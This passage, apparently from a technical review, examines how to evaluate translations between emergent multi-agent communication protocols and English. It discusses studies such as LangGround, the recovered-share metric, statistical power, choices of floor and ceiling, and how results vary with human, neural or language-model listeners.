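*U* is the reward in the game, *m* is the speaker's belief about what it saw, and m̂ is the listener's reconstruction of that belief from the message *w*. The middle term therefore penalises messages that lead the listener to a wrong reconstruction, even if the team wins the round. The last term, the mutual information between *m* and *w*, is the protocol's complexity, or the number of bits a message carries about what the speaker saw. A protocol with eight equally common messages, each used with perfect consistency, has a complexity of three bits. The three weights λ set how much each term counts. In this experiment, Tucker and colleagues varied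 the weight on the middle term and trained five teams at each setting.

The pictures came from a collection of 25,000 photographs, each with about 36 names people had given the object in it. For one photograph, most people had written "bird" but some had written "duck". To simulate an English speaker, the researchers drew one of a photograph's names at random. They converted the name to a standard word embedding, then used a linear map to convert the embedding to a vector for the listener. A linear map can only stretch, rotate and flatten a space, so it can work well only if the agents' messages and the English words already have a similar arrangement, with "duck" close to "goose" and far from "sofa" in both. Fitting the map also required pairs of an agent's vector and an English name for the same picture, which Andreas and colleagues' belief matching does not need.

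The English speaker and trained listener scored higher as the protocol became more informative, but their score roughly levelled off once the protocol was as informative as the English names were estimated to be. Pairs of agents kept benefiting from more informative messages when they played with kinds of pictures they had not trained on. Tucker and colleagues conclude that the English speaker had become the limiting factor. For example, if the agents have separate messages for ducks and other birds, a speaker who says "bird" can't use that distinction.

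The bottleneck, though, comes more from this simulated speaker than from English. The people who supplied the names were naming an object in a photograph, not helping someone choose between two. Someone who saw a duck next to a sparrow would probably say "duck", or add that it was the one on the water. A speaker that chose words to distinguish one picture from the other might therefore gain from a more detailed protocol. The colour data in the 2017 study have the same weakness, which probably lowered the agents' score there as well.

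The researchers also compared the agents' messages with English without having the agents play a game. Using 100 pictures, they checked whether pairs that were close together in the agents' message space were also close together among the English embeddings. For their best design, the correlation rose until the protocol matched English in informativeness, then fell as the protocol became more informative. The task score did not fall with it. The extra detail therefore made the arrangement of the messages less like that of English words, but it did not stop the listener from using the words it received.

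### Inserting a word and watching the response

In all these tests the speaker is a recording or a stored description. A researcher can interact with an agent a little more directly by typing a message and watching what the agent does. Toquebiau and colleagues did this with agents that had trained to hunt prey together on a grid. They put the agents in an empty world, sent them a message that prey was to the north, south, east or west, and compared the probability of each move with its probability when there was no message.

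The agents mostly became more likely to move in the direction named. The effect was less clear for some messages, such as "Prey West". These agents already tended to go left when they received no message, and the researchers measured each change relative to that baseline probability. An agent that goes left 25 percent of the time without a message can double that probability, but one that already goes left 60 percent of the time cannot.

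The agents had already learned a small vocabulary of compass words in training, from descriptions that a simple program supplied, so the experiment uses no translator. It tests comprehension, and shows that the words affect what the agents do. This isn't guaranteed, because agents may learn to produce sensible messages but ignore the ones they receive.

The experiment also doesn't test cooperation, because the empty world had no prey to catch and so no task score. An agent might turn north when it receives the word "north" and still be little help to a person who needed it to approach from the other side. To test cooperation, one could let a person play as one of the hunters and count how many prey the team caught.

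### Live mixed teams

Li, Nourkhiz Mahjoub and colleagues (2024), in *Language Grounded Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with Human-interpretable Communication*, let both sides respond to each other. Their method, LangGround, steers a protocol towards English while the agents are still developing it. They first had teams of GPT-4 agents play the same tasks and recorded what each one wrote, along with what it saw and did. When a learning agent later came to a situation and action that the recordings covered, the training added a penalty of

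1 − cos(c, h)

where *c* is the agent's message, a vector of 256 numbers, and *h* is the embedding of what GPT-4 wrote. The cosine is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction, so an agent could avoid the penalty by sending what GPT-4 would have written. The agents also earned the ordinary task reward. When Li and colleagues gave the penalty too much weight, the agents could not learn the task properly, and when they gave it too little, the messages did not line up with English.

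The embedding model converts an English sentence into a vector, which the agents receive. To translate an agent's vector into English, the translator looks up the recorded sentence with the closest embedding. It can therefore return only sentences that GPT-4 had already written, about 1,900 to 2,550 for each task.

In two of the tasks, three predators on a five-by-five grid all had to reach a stationary prey within 20 steps. The predators had a vision range of one square in the easier version, but in the harder one they could detect the prey only by landing on it. The third task was search and rescue, with five bombs in five rooms and a limit of 100 steps. Some bombs needed two or three coloured wire cutters in the right order, and each of the three players carried only two of the three colours, so they had to coordinate.

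Each mixed team had two trained agents and one GPT-4 agent, which stood in for a person. Li and colleagues ran eight episodes with the agents from each of three training runs, 24 in all for each kind of team, and counted the steps until the team finished. For comparison, they also teamed GPT-4 with agents that sent no messages, and with agents that had learned, with no alignment to English, to send messages from which another network could reconstruct what the sender saw.

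They report standard deviations, which describe how much single episodes varied. Dividing these by the square root of 24, or about 4.9, gives the standard errors, which show how far the averages can be trusted. The table gives the mean number of steps with its standard error. Fewer steps are better.

| Team | Prey search, vision 1 | Prey search, vision 0 | Search and rescue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three LangGround agents | 4.3 ± 0.2 | 10.9 ± 0.9 | 22.0 ± 0.9 |
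| Three GPT-4 agents | 6.8 ± 1.1 | 11.6 ± 1.1 | 15.9 ± 0.7 |
| Two LangGround agents and GPT-4 | 8.5 ± 1.2 | 15.5 ± 1.0 | 23.2 ± 2.2 |
| Two unaligned agents and GPT-4 | 10.3 ± 1.3 | 17.5 ± 0.9 | 20.3 ± 1.9 |
| Two silent agents and GPT-4 | 10.6 ± 1.2 | 20.0 ± 0.0 | 32.4 ± 2.7 |

The silent team's 20.0 ± 0.0 means that all 24 of its episodes ran to the 20-step limit. It would have needed more steps to finish, if it ever did, so its disadvantage is larger than the table shows.

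The standard error of the difference between two teams' means is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors. For LangGround and silent partners in search and rescue, the difference is 32.4 − 23.2 = 9.2 steps, with a standard error of √(2.17² + 2.75²) = 3.5. A difference of more than about two standard errors is unlikely to be chance.

| Steps saved by | Prey search, vision 1 | Prey search, vision 0 | Search and rescue |
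|---|---|---|---|
| LangGround over silent partners | 2.1 ± 1.7 | 4.5 ± 1.0 | 9.2 ± 3.5 |
| LangGround over unaligned partners | 1.8 ± 1.8 | 2.0 ± 1.4 | −2.9 ± 2.8 |
| Unaligned over silent partners | 0.3 ± 1.8 | 2.5 ± 0.9 | 12.1 ± 3.3 |

LangGround agents were clearly better partners than silent agents in two of the three tasks. They were not clearly better than unaligned agents in any task, and in search and rescue they needed about three more steps on average. The differences are probably less clear than the calculation suggests, because it treats all 24 episodes as independent when each set of trained agents played eight of them. If one training run went well by chance, all eight of its episodes benefited.

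Li and colleagues credit the LangGround teams' advantage to information that the agents shared with GPT-4 in the aligned language. The comparison with silent partners can't establish this, because the unaligned agents also clearly beat the silent ones in the same two tasks, though GPT-4 presumably couldn't understand much of their messages. Each team contained two trained agents that had learned to understand each other, so their messages could have saved the team steps even if GPT-4 understood none of them.

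LangGround agents may also be better partners because they move more like GPT-4. Li and colleagues note that the penalty guides what the agents do as well as what they send, since they learn from the records of successful GPT-4 teams. GPT-4 should find such agents easier to work with even if they couldn't send messages. A cleaner test would keep the same LangGround agents and scramble only the translations that pass between them and GPT-4. If the team then needed more steps, the scrambled translations would be the only possible cause.

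Measures of resemblance to English did little to predict the weak result in search and rescue. LangGround raised the cosine similarity between the agents' messages and GPT-4's by 0.79 there, almost as much as the 0.81 and 0.82 in the prey searches. In another experiment, Li and colleagues left some prey locations out of the training and compared the messages about them with GPT-4's. The average similarity was 0.81 both for prey at square (1,3) and for prey at (1,1). The example they print for (1,3) names the right square, but the one for (1,1) sends the team to (1,0). The location is the part of the message that matters, because the predators can't see the prey until they land on it.

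Li and colleagues suggest that harder tasks, such as search and rescue, lead the agents to tailor their messages to the task, which makes the messages harder for unfamiliar partners to understand. This is plausible, but three tasks and such uncertain differences aren't enough to confirm it.

Toquebiau and colleagues tested the grounding method differently, by giving agents unfamiliar partners. They built their own version of the method and trained several separate teams of four to hunt prey on a larger grid. Then they mixed the teams, replacing one or more members with agents from other training runs. In the most mixed teams, all four agents came from different runs. The mixed teams had no translator. If the method had tied every run's messages to the same English embeddings, agents from different runs should have understood one another fairly well.

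Teams with this grounding lost about as much performance from mixing as teams whose protocols had no grounding. Agents that had learned to write and read actual words lost only a moderate amount and did best in every mixture. Some of the loss may have come from clashing habits of movement, which Toquebiau and colleagues could not separate from misunderstanding. Agents that never communicated lost only a little, so clashing habits alone seem to do little harm, at least among agents that have not learned to rely on their partners' messages.

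The researchers also measured how well the messages clustered by meaning, using a silhouette score, which is near 1 when messages about the same thing form tight, separate groups and near 0 when the groups overlap. The score was 0.59 for the agents that used words, measured on the internal vectors from which they wrote their messages, and 0.06 for the grounded agents' messages. A translator that looks up the nearest sentence would have trouble with the grounded agents' messages, because the nearest sentence to a message about prey in the north might well be about prey in the east.

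This result counts against the idea that grounding alone produces a shared language, but the experiment differed from the original. Its messages had 4 numbers instead of 256, which left much less room to reproduce the arrangement of English sentences. The descriptions came from a simple program rather than from GPT-4, and no English-speaking partner took part.

*Learning Efficient and Interpretable Multi-Agent Communication*, a 2026 conference paper by Du, Wu and colleagues, addresses the same problem. The agents learn compressed symbols, which training aligns with human concepts using text from a language model. A contrastive objective also rewards agents for sending matching messages in matching situations, so that teammates can understand one another. Du, Wu and colleagues report better task performance and interpretability than earlier methods. Consistency within a team is a weaker property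 than the one Toquebiau and colleagues tested, because agents that train together can agree on a convention that another team does not share.

All these methods assume that a newcomer will find a protocol easier to learn if it is closer to English. *GlossoGen* (2026) offers some evidence against this. It studied teams of language models that had invented their own written protocols. The researchers replaced one member of a team with a new model, gave it varying amounts of the team's message history, and compared the new team's success over the next 11 rounds with the original team's over the same rounds. Among the protocols they examined closely, newcomers picked up some English-like ones well and others badly, and the same was true of protocols that hardly looked like English. The newcomers had the message history to learn from and no translator, so this doesn't show how well English would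 work as an intermediate language. But it suggests that some partners could learn an unfamiliar protocol from examples of its use.

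## Turning a task score into a measure of the translation

When Andreas and colleagues passed people's translated messages to an agent in the driving game, the agent completed 67 percent of its games. That score is hard to interpret without two others. The agent completed 64 percent with random vectors, and two agents using their own protocol completed only 71 percent. Most of the 67 percent came from driving that needed no understanding of the messages, and even a perfect translation might have added only a few points.

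The recovered share puts the three numbers together:

recovered share = (mixed pair − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The measure is 0 when the translated messages help no more than useless ones, and 1 when the mixed pair does as well as the ceiling. For the driving game, random vectors can serve as the floor and the agent pair as the ceiling.

| | Random vectors | Direct | Belief-matching | Agent pair |
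|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average reward | 1.35 | 1.49 | 1.54 | 1.93 |
| Completion rate | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.71 |

Belief matching recovers (1.54 − 1.35) / (1.93 − 1.35) = 0.19 / 0.58, or about 33 percent of the reward gap, and 0.03 / 0.07, or about 43 percent of the completion gap. The direct translator recovers 24 percent of the reward gap and the same 43 percent of the completion gap.

The share makes scores on different scales comparable. Wu and Xiao (2026), in *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI*, use the same ratio for pairs of agents that have to tell each other a hidden state, with silence as the floor and perfect play as the ceiling. When they scored the same games in four ways, messages raised the score by 29 to 75 points depending on the method, but closed 83 to 87 percent of the gap under all four.

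But a share also doesn't show how small the underlying numbers are. If each of the 100 recorded driving games ran once per translator, 43 percent of the completion gap is three games.

### How many games a comparison needs

The standard error of a completion rate *p* over *n* independent games is √(p(1 − p)/n). For a rate of 0.67 over 100 games, that is 0.047, which is larger than the gain of 0.03. The gain is the difference between two uncertain rates, so its standard error is larger, about 0.067. The gap between floor and ceiling is 0.07, with a standard error of about 0.066 if the agent pairs also played 100 games. The 43 percent is the ratio of these two differences, so it is also very uncertain.

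A standard formula gives the number of games that each condition needs to separate two rates:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5 percent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference. For scores of 0.64 and 0.67, the formula gives 7.84 · 0.4515 / 0.0009, or roughly 3,900 games in each condition. With only 100 games each, the experiment would miss any difference smaller than about 13 points more often than not, and the whole gap from floor to ceiling is seven points. The colour game would need only about 130 rounds per translator to separate its scores of 0.72 and 0.86.

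The figure of 3,900 applies when each condition gets its own fresh games. Replaying the same starting states under both conditions takes fewer, because starts that are easy or hopeless whatever the messages cancel out of the comparison, leaving only those where one condition succeeds and the other fails. If *d* is the fraction of such starts, the bracket in the formula becomes d − (p₂ − p₁)². With unrelated games, outcomes would differ about 45 percent of the time, which gives 3,900 again. If outcomes differ on 15 percent of starts, 9 percent in favour of the translation and 6 percent against, about 1,300 starts are enough. If they differ on only 5 percent, split 4 to 1, about 430 are enough.

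*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends paired comparisons like this for testing language models, because they increase precision without requiring more data. Andreas and colleagues could have made such a comparison, since they tested every translator on the same recorded games, but they report only averages. Even the most favourable pattern of results, in which belief matching completed every game that random vectors completed plus three more, would not have been convincing. If the two methods were equally good, three disagreements would all go the same way one time in four.

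Researchers can also reduce the noise within each start by running it several times and averaging, since an agent whose choices or channel are partly random may succeed on one run and fail on the next. In Miller's example, where the chance of success varies evenly from 0 to 1 across test items, two runs per item cut the variance by a third and four runs cut it by half. No number of runs can cut it by more than two thirds, because the rest comes from which items happen to be in the test. On a programming test with 164 problems, Wang (2025) reports in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* that two typical models have to differ by 11 points for the result to be significant without pairing, by 8 points with pairing, and by only 2 to 4 points with pairing and averaging. Whether averaging helps as much in cooperative games depends on how random the agents are. Wu and Xiao go further and give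 both runs of a pair the same random numbers, so that the runs can differ only because of the changed message.

Running 100 recorded games 39 times each gives 3,900 results but only 100 different situations, so treating the results as independent will make the error bars too small. Miller found this effect with related questions in one reading test, where the true standard errors were three times those calculated as if the questions were independent. Episodes that share a trained team, as in the LangGround experiments, have the same problem.

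### What to use as the floor

"No usable information" can mean several things, and each makes a different comparison.

| Floor | What the listener receives | What a higher score with the translation shows |
|---|---|---|
| Random translation | A message drawn at random from the available stock | The choice of message matters |
| Shuffled messages | The translator's output from another round | The message helps because it belongs to this round |
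| Silence | Nothing | Translated messages are better than none |
| Untranslated message | The original | The translator adds something the listener could not work out alone |

Random translations and shuffled ones differ in how often each message appears. A random draw may often pick messages that the translator would seldom choose, and a listener may handle these badly just because they are rare. Shuffling keeps each message as frequent as it was in the translator's output. In a game with several steps, shuffling should also keep the timing, as Wu and Xiao did by taking a token that the same agent had sent at the same step of another episode.

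But shuffled messages can do harm. A driver who reads "you first" when the other car is not waiting may cause a crash that silence would have avoided. Such harm lowers the floor and makes the translation look better. Choosing between silence and shuffled messages made little difference in one of Wu and Xiao's experiments, where they forced a transmission error and measured how much the sender's next message helped its partner. That message was worth 7.5 points compared with silence and 7.9 compared with a shuffled message.

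The score without messages is the natural baseline for deciding whether a translator is worth using at all, but it can mislead when the listener has never gone without messages. Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019), in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, warn that neural networks are sensitive to unfamiliar inputs. An agent may fail when a researcher sets its messages to zero, even if those messages never contained anything useful. To find out how much communication helps, they recommend training a second set of agents from scratch without a channel. Those agents may have learned to do the task without messages, as agents could in FindGoal, a game from *Learning to Ground Multi-Agent Communication with Autoencoders* (2021), though they did better with messages. But because the second set are different agents, their score is an imperfect baseline for a translator that serves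 the original listener. Shuffling messages gives a better baseline, because the listener stays the same and every message is of a familiar kind.

An untranslated message of 64 numbers is no more use to a person than silence, but it may still affect another agent. Wu and Xiao paired senders and receivers from different training runs, in 90 combinations, and passed the tokens between them untranslated. A token from its own partner raised a receiver's probability for the correct state from 0.33 to 0.80, while a stranger's token raised it by 0.001 on average. The effect varied widely around that average. Some codes happened to agree, but in 51 of the 90 combinations the messages were worse than silence, because the receiver confidently misread them. A researcher who tests a single pair might therefore get an unusually high or low floor. The untranslated floor can also be high when the messages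 look like words. People shown GPT-4o's invented words for flags chose the right flag out of ten 43 percent of the time, so a translator would have to beat 43 percent rather than the 10 percent expected by chance.

Measuring a floor is also safer than calculating it. In Levy and colleagues' picture game, untrained agents were right 54 percent of the time with two pictures and 14 percent with ten, slightly but clearly above the 50 and 10 percent expected from guessing. One possible reason is that the two agents shared a vision network.

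A stricter floor is the score with a message that means nearly the right thing. In *Emergent Communication of Generalizations*, Mu and Goodman (2021) trained a "teacher" network to describe a concept, such as red triangles, in a few symbols to a "student" network, which had to sort pictures by whether they fitted the concept. They then trained a model to build messages for combined concepts from the agents' messages for the parts, and gave these to the student in place of the teacher's. This is a swap within one protocol rather than a translation, but the scoring problem is the same. For combinations the model had not seen, in games where teacher and student looked at different pictures, the student scored 84 percent with the teacher's messages, 70 percent with the constructed ones and 50 percent with random ones, a recovered share of 59 percent. With the teacher's message for the most similar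 other concept, the student scored 56 percent. Measured from that floor, the recovered share falls to 50 percent, because 6 of the 20 points gained over random messages needed only a roughly right message.

### What to use as the ceiling

An agent pair and a human pair can give very different shares for the same translation. The table uses belief matching and a floor of 0.50, and its driving rows refer to the belief test.

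| Game and direction | Mixed pair | Share with agent pair as ceiling | Share with human pair as ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colours, agent to human | 0.86 | 72% | 109% |
| Birds, agent to human | 0.75 | 56% | 93% |
| Driving, agent to human | 0.57 | 20% | 26% |
| Colours, human to agent | 0.73 | 46% | 70% |
| Birds, human to agent | 0.60 | 22% | 37% |
| Driving, human to agent | 0.61 | 31% | 41% |

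A share of 109 percent means only that the agent's messages distinguished the colours better than the human speakers' words did, not that the translation carried more than the agent's message contained. The translation still lost more than a quarter of the message's value to the agent's own partner. A human ceiling can show whether a translated agent communicates as well as a person would, but it can't show that nothing was lost.

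The fairer measure of loss in translation uses the native pair with the same speaker as its ceiling. On this measure, the shares for colours are nearly equal, at 72 percent when the agent speaks and 70 percent when the person does. The share for birds is higher when the agent speaks (56 against 37 percent), while the share for driving is higher when the person speaks (41 against 20 percent).

The human ceiling is sometimes the higher one. Human pairs completed 77 percent of their driving games, compared with 71 percent for agent pairs. Using 0.77 as the ceiling lowers the translator's share of the completion gap from 43 to 23 percent. Neither ceiling quite fits that experiment, because both kinds of native pair played with live partners while the mixed pair played with a recording. A closer match would be to record one agent's moves and messages in a game between agents, then replay them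 to another agent without a translator. Any shortfall from the live agent pair would then be due to the replay.

A third option is to give the listener the best description available. The result is a ceiling that accounts for limits in the listener's eyesight or understanding, which can lower the score even when the translation is good. Mu and Goodman did this for the student's sorting task. With coloured shapes, they could supply the exact definition of the concept, and listeners scored 99.8 percent. In the game with different pictures, listeners given the agents' own messages scored 88 percent for familiar concepts and 75 percent for new ones, so the listeners' abilities did not cause the lower scores.

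With photographs of birds, the "ideal" description was a caption someone had written for one picture of the target species. Listeners scored 79 percent with these captions for familiar species and 71 percent for new ones, compared with 88 and 73 percent with the agents' messages. Taking 50 percent as the floor, the agents recovered 130 and 112 percent of the supposed upper bound. Mu and Goodman reasonably take this as a sign that the agents' language works well, but it also shows that the captions were not ideal. Like the people who named the colours, the caption writers had not seen the wrong candidates, and they would need to see them for their captions to provide a usable ceiling.

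### Checking that the listener uses the messages

Players in a reference game only send and interpret messages, so a score well above the floor is good evidence that the messages matter. For more complex games, where communication plays only a supporting part, *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020) advises first checking whether the messages matter. In a driving game, for example, a car can cross an intersection without using the messages if it drives carefully.

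Lowe and colleagues distinguish positive signalling, where messages depend on what the sender sees or does, from positive listening, where messages change what the receiver does. In their experiment, agents showed positive signalling but hardly any positive listening. Two agents with partly shared interests saw a random table of payoffs, exchanged messages and then each chose an action. The messages predicted the sender's next action, but in 89 percent of the smallest games and 99.9 percent of the largest, changing the message had practically no effect on the other agent's choice. When the researchers replaced every message with a random one throughout training, the messages that agents tried to send predicted their actions just as well, and the average reward in the smallest games was 1.42 instead of 1.43. The messages predicted actions because the agents used the same network layers to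 produce both, and the correlation almost disappeared when messages and actions had separate networks.

Even if a translator rendered those messages perfectly, as "I will take the first option", the task score would be the same as with nonsense. Calculating the recovered share would then mean dividing by a gap of about zero. So before testing a translator, one should scramble the native pair's messages and check that the score drops.

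Lowe and colleagues also propose measuring the listener's response directly, with what they call the causal influence of communication. The researcher holds the situation fixed, gives the listener each possible message *m* in turn, and records the probability of each action *a*. The influence in that situation is

Σ p(m) · p(a | m) · log₂ [ p(a | m) / p(a) ]

summed over messages and actions, and then averaged over many situations. Suppose two messages are equally common, and the listener chooses the olive patch 90 percent of the time after one and 10 percent after the other. The influence is 0.53 bits. If the listener ignores the messages it is zero, and if it always obeys them it is one bit. Holding the situation fixed is important. An agent might respond to "you first" by going forward on one road layout and waiting on another, and an average over both would wrongly suggest that the message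 had no effect.

Influence helps to explain a score, although it does not show that the listener understood correctly. A mixed pair with a good score and almost no influence is probably playing a game that needs few messages. If influence is high and the score is poor, the listener is acting on the messages but misreading them, as many of Wu and Xiao's mismatched receivers did.

### What the wrong candidates demand

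Even with a sound floor and ceiling, the share depends on the candidates that the listener has to choose from. Suppose a translated phrase always fits the target, and also fits each wrong candidate with probability *s*. The listener picks at random among the candidates that fit. With *k* wrong candidates, the chance of success is

[1 − (1 − s)^(k+1)] / [(k + 1) · s]

| Chance that the phrase fits a wrong candidate | Score with 2 candidates | Share | Score with 10 candidates | Share |
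|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.995 | 99% | 0.96 | 95% |
| 10% | 0.95 | 90% | 0.65 | 61% |
| 50% | 0.75 | 50% | 0.20 | 11% |
| 100% | 0.50 | 0% | 0.10 | 0% |

The shares are measured on a scale that runs from the score expected by guessing to a perfect score. This corrects for lucky guesses but not for how much the game requires of the translation. The same phrase, if it also fits one wrong picture in ten, looks excellent with two candidates and mediocre with ten.

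Similarity between candidates affects the score through *s*. The word "goat" rules out almost all the photographs in a random collection, but few in a collection of goats. Denamganaï and Walker describe an experiment that drew wrong candidates from the target's usual surroundings, so that a goat appeared with sheep and cows more often than with a bike or an eggplant. This made the game markedly harder for the agents to learn and changed the structure of the language they developed.

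In Levy and colleagues' game, the number of candidate pictures affected scores more than their similarity did. With two pictures, the trained agents scored between 94 and 97 percent, whether the wrong picture was random or from the target's own category. With ten, they scored between 71 and 80 percent. But the agents had trained separately for each kind of game, so they could develop messages for the distinctions it required. Similar pictures could therefore lower a coarse translation's score much more than they lowered the agents' scores.

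## How the verdict depends on who listens

The score of 0.86 for translated colour messages depends on the listener as well as the translator. Andreas and colleagues wanted a test that other researchers could repeat and compare, so their listener was a small regression model fitted to human data, and they did not recruit people to judge every translation. The model scores how well a phrase fits each of two possible states and picks the better fit. It treats the phrase as a bag of words, ignoring their order. Its choices matched those of people 83 percent of the time for colours and 77 percent for both birds and driving.

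Two listeners guessing at random between two options would agree half the time. From that baseline, 83 percent is about two thirds of the way to perfect agreement, and 77 percent is a little over half. People also disagree with one another, especially about vague phrases, so the model may not account for all of the mismatch. The study doesn't report how often people disagree.

### Why average agreement can hide a wrong ranking

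Suppose that people and a simulated listener each play 100 rounds with translator A and 100 with translator B, choosing between two candidates. The simulated listener makes the same choice as people in 80 rounds out of 100 with both translators. Since there are only two candidates, exactly one of the two listeners is right whenever they disagree. (The numbers are invented.)

| | Translator A | Translator B |
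|---|---|---|
| Rounds that people get right | 80 | 70 |
| Disagreements in which people are right | 20 | 5 |
| Disagreements in which the simulated listener is right | 0 | 15 |
| Rounds that the simulated listener gets right | 60 | 80 |

People do better with A, but the simulated listener does better with B. This reversal can't be seen in the 80 percent agreement rate, which measures how often people and the simulated listener agree but not which translator their disagreements favour. If the disagreements were spread evenly over right and wrong answers, the simulated listener would get 68 rounds right with A and 62 with B. It would then rank the translators correctly, although the gap would shrink from ten points to six.

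By the same arithmetic, if the 83 percent agreement rate also held for the translated colour words in the 2017 results, real people could have scored anywhere from 0.69 to 0.97 with the belief-matching translator and from 0.55 to 0.89 with the direct one. These ranges overlap, so the agreement rate can't rule out that people would have scored higher with the direct translator. For example, if the simulated listener was right in three quarters of the disagreements over the belief-matching translator's words, and people were right in three quarters of those over the direct translator's, people would have scored 0.775 with belief matching and 0.805 with the direct translator.

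A milder bias is easier to imagine, because the simulated listener and the belief-matching translator learned from the same human data. If the few people who used a rare colour word used it oddly, both models would learn the odd meaning. The translator could then choose that word and the simulated listener would interpret it as intended, while a real person might not. The direct translator tends to choose common words, so it would benefit less from this shared error.

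### Captions that help a network but not people

*Communication breakdown* (Dessì, Gualdoni and colleagues, 2022), a study of image captions, provides the clearest reversal between two kinds of listener. It used 1,872 sets of ten frames, each taken from a single video scene, so the frames in a set were often nearly identical. One frame in each set was the target. People had already captioned each target while viewing the other nine frames, with instructions to take them into account. A neural network, ClipCap, then wrote a second caption for each target without seeing the other frames.

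The neural listener, a retriever built on CLIP, compared the caption with all ten frames and picked the closest match. It found the target 27.9 percent of the time with neural captions and 17.4 percent with human ones, compared with 10 percent for guessing.

The researchers then gave both kinds of caption to people. They used all 522 sets in which the retriever had succeeded with the neural caption, plus 522 randomly chosen sets in which it had failed. The retriever's score with neural captions on these 1,044 sets was therefore 50 percent by design. Each of 36 online participants answered 58 questions, so one person read each caption.

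| Listener | Human captions | Neural captions |
|---|---|---|
| People | 54.3% | 12.8% |
| Neural retriever | 16.3% | 50.0% (fixed by the selection) |

The 50 percent overstates how well the retriever usually does, and 27.9 percent is the better figure. But the selection can't explain why people scored barely above chance, because it favoured sets in which the neural captions had worked for the retriever.

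The people who wrote the human captions had seen the other frames. That helps to explain why people preferred those captions, but it makes it more puzzling that the retriever did better with the neural ones. When the researchers left the retriever with only the target and the two frames nearest to it, it still scored 48.7 percent with the neural captions, where guessing would give 33.3 percent. This suggests that the neural captions did more than help it rule out the frames furthest from the target.

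Many of the neural captions look vague or plainly wrong to a human reader. One describes a person holding a water bottle with a dog in it. Yet the captions' wording often changed between neighbouring frames. Since the captioner and the retriever both process pictures with versions of CLIP, a small change in the picture may alter the caption in a way the retriever can detect. Dessì and colleagues don't know how this works, and they tested only one captioner with one retriever.

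The human score of 54.3 percent is also a little uncertain. The researchers replaced six participants, some of whom may have scored low on the human captions, and this probably raised the average slightly. But the task was hard even for careful readers. Three of the researchers tried it and scored 52, 56 and 76 percent.

All these captions were in English from the start, so the study applies to translated protocols only by analogy. A translator could also produce English that a network can use but a person cannot. For example, if CLIP scored well with Levy and colleagues' photograph translations, people might still be unable to pick the right photograph from them.

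### Training for one listener and testing with another

A year later, some of the same researchers trained a captioner to help a neural listener and found that people benefited too. In *Cross-Domain Image Captioning with Discriminative Finetuning* (Dessì, Bevilacqua and colleagues, 2023), the captioner, ClipCap, described a picture, and a CLIP retriever had to find it among 100. The captioner's reward was the logarithm of the probability the retriever assigned to the right picture. The retriever did not change during training.

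For the human test, the researchers built 500 sets of ten similar pictures, leaving out near-duplicates. The table also gives BLEU scores against the human captions.

| Caption | Retriever, 100 pictures | People, 10 similar pictures | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by people | 81.6% | 42.8% | |
| ClipCap before the extra training | 82.5% | 36.2% | 7.3 |
| ClipCap after the extra training | 94.4% | 47.6% | 3.9 |

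The training improved the captions for both listeners but nearly halved the captions' BLEU score. A researcher who only compared texts would have concluded that the captions got worse.

The tuned captions also did better than the human ones, but those were easy to beat. The human captions came from pictures on web pages, and many made little sense elsewhere; one described its picture only as digital art. Assuming one reader per caption, the tuned captions' lead over the human ones is only about 1.5 standard errors, compared with 3.7 over the untuned ones.

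The choice of pictures probably explains much of the contrast with the earlier study. The training made the captioner use more colour words and other plain visual terms, which help people when the pictures differ in visible ways, but few ordinary words can distinguish two nearly identical video frames. Dessì and colleagues also suggest switching between several retrievers during training, so that the captioner doesn't adapt to the quirks of one. The same precaution makes sense in an interchange test, because a translator that does well with several unrelated listeners is less likely to depend on the quirks of any one of them.

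An older experiment is well known for the opposite result, that networks' progress in playing with each other did not benefit people. *Evaluating Visual Conversational Agents via Cooperative Human-AI Games* (Chattopadhyay, Yadav and colleagues, 2017) used a guessing game in which one player sees a secret picture and answers nine questions about it. The questioner then clicks on pictures in a pool until they find the right one. One version of the answering network had learned to imitate human answers. A second version was trained further with reinforcement learning by playing the game with a questioning network.

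In 560 games, people needed an average of 6.86 guesses with the first version and 7.19 with the second, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.44). The researchers also had questioning networks play the human role. The table shows the average number of guesses, so lower is better.

| Questioner | Answerer trained by imitation | Answerer with further training |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 6.9 | 7.2 |
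| Network trained by imitation | 5.6 | 5.3 |
| Network with further training | 4.7 | 4.7 |

Chattopadhyay and colleagues conclude that progress measured between AI systems does not seem to predict progress with people. Their table also supports a simpler explanation, that most of the improvement was in the questioner, the player people replaced. Further training of both networks lowered the average from 5.6 guesses to 4.7, but changing only the answerer lowered it to 5.3. With the further-trained questioner, changing the answerer made no difference.

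The human test could not have detected a gain of 0.3 guesses, because the margin of error on each human average was more than half a guess. So the experiment gives little evidence that people failed to benefit from a better answerer. It does show why researchers should change one player at a time before crediting the message with a team's improvement.

### Prompted language models in place of people

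A prompted language model is a convenient substitute for a person because it already knows English and needs no training for the game. In the flag experiment of Carmeli and colleagues, the results depended heavily on which model played the listener. Besides the 15 people and the second copy of GPT-4o, three other models tried to pick out the flags without seeing the lexicon.

| Listener | Plain English, up to five words | Single compressed words |
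|---|---|---|
| 15 people | 85% | 43% |
| Average of four models | 80% | 47% |
| GPT-4o | 97% | 71% |
| Pixtral | 40% | 24% |

The average of the four models comes close to the human scores, but partly by luck. With only one listener, the results could have been misleading: Pixtral, a model with 12 billion parameters, would have made even plain English look like a poor way to describe flags, and GPT-4o would have made the compressed words look far more usable than people found them. GPT-4o is a stronger model, and it may also be better at interpreting words that another copy of itself made up. The human averages are uncertain too, since a different group of 15 people might have scored several points higher or lower.

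Prompted models also differ from people as speakers. Some of the best evidence comes from tests of customer-service agents, where a model often plays the customer. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 such simulators with 451 people on 165 tasks. The simulated customers were too cooperative and seldom showed realistic frustration or ambiguity, and agents succeeded more often with them than with people. In an interchange test, a simulated speaker with the same habits would give the translator clearer sentences than a person would. The GPT-4 partner in the LangGround experiments may have made those tests easier in this way.

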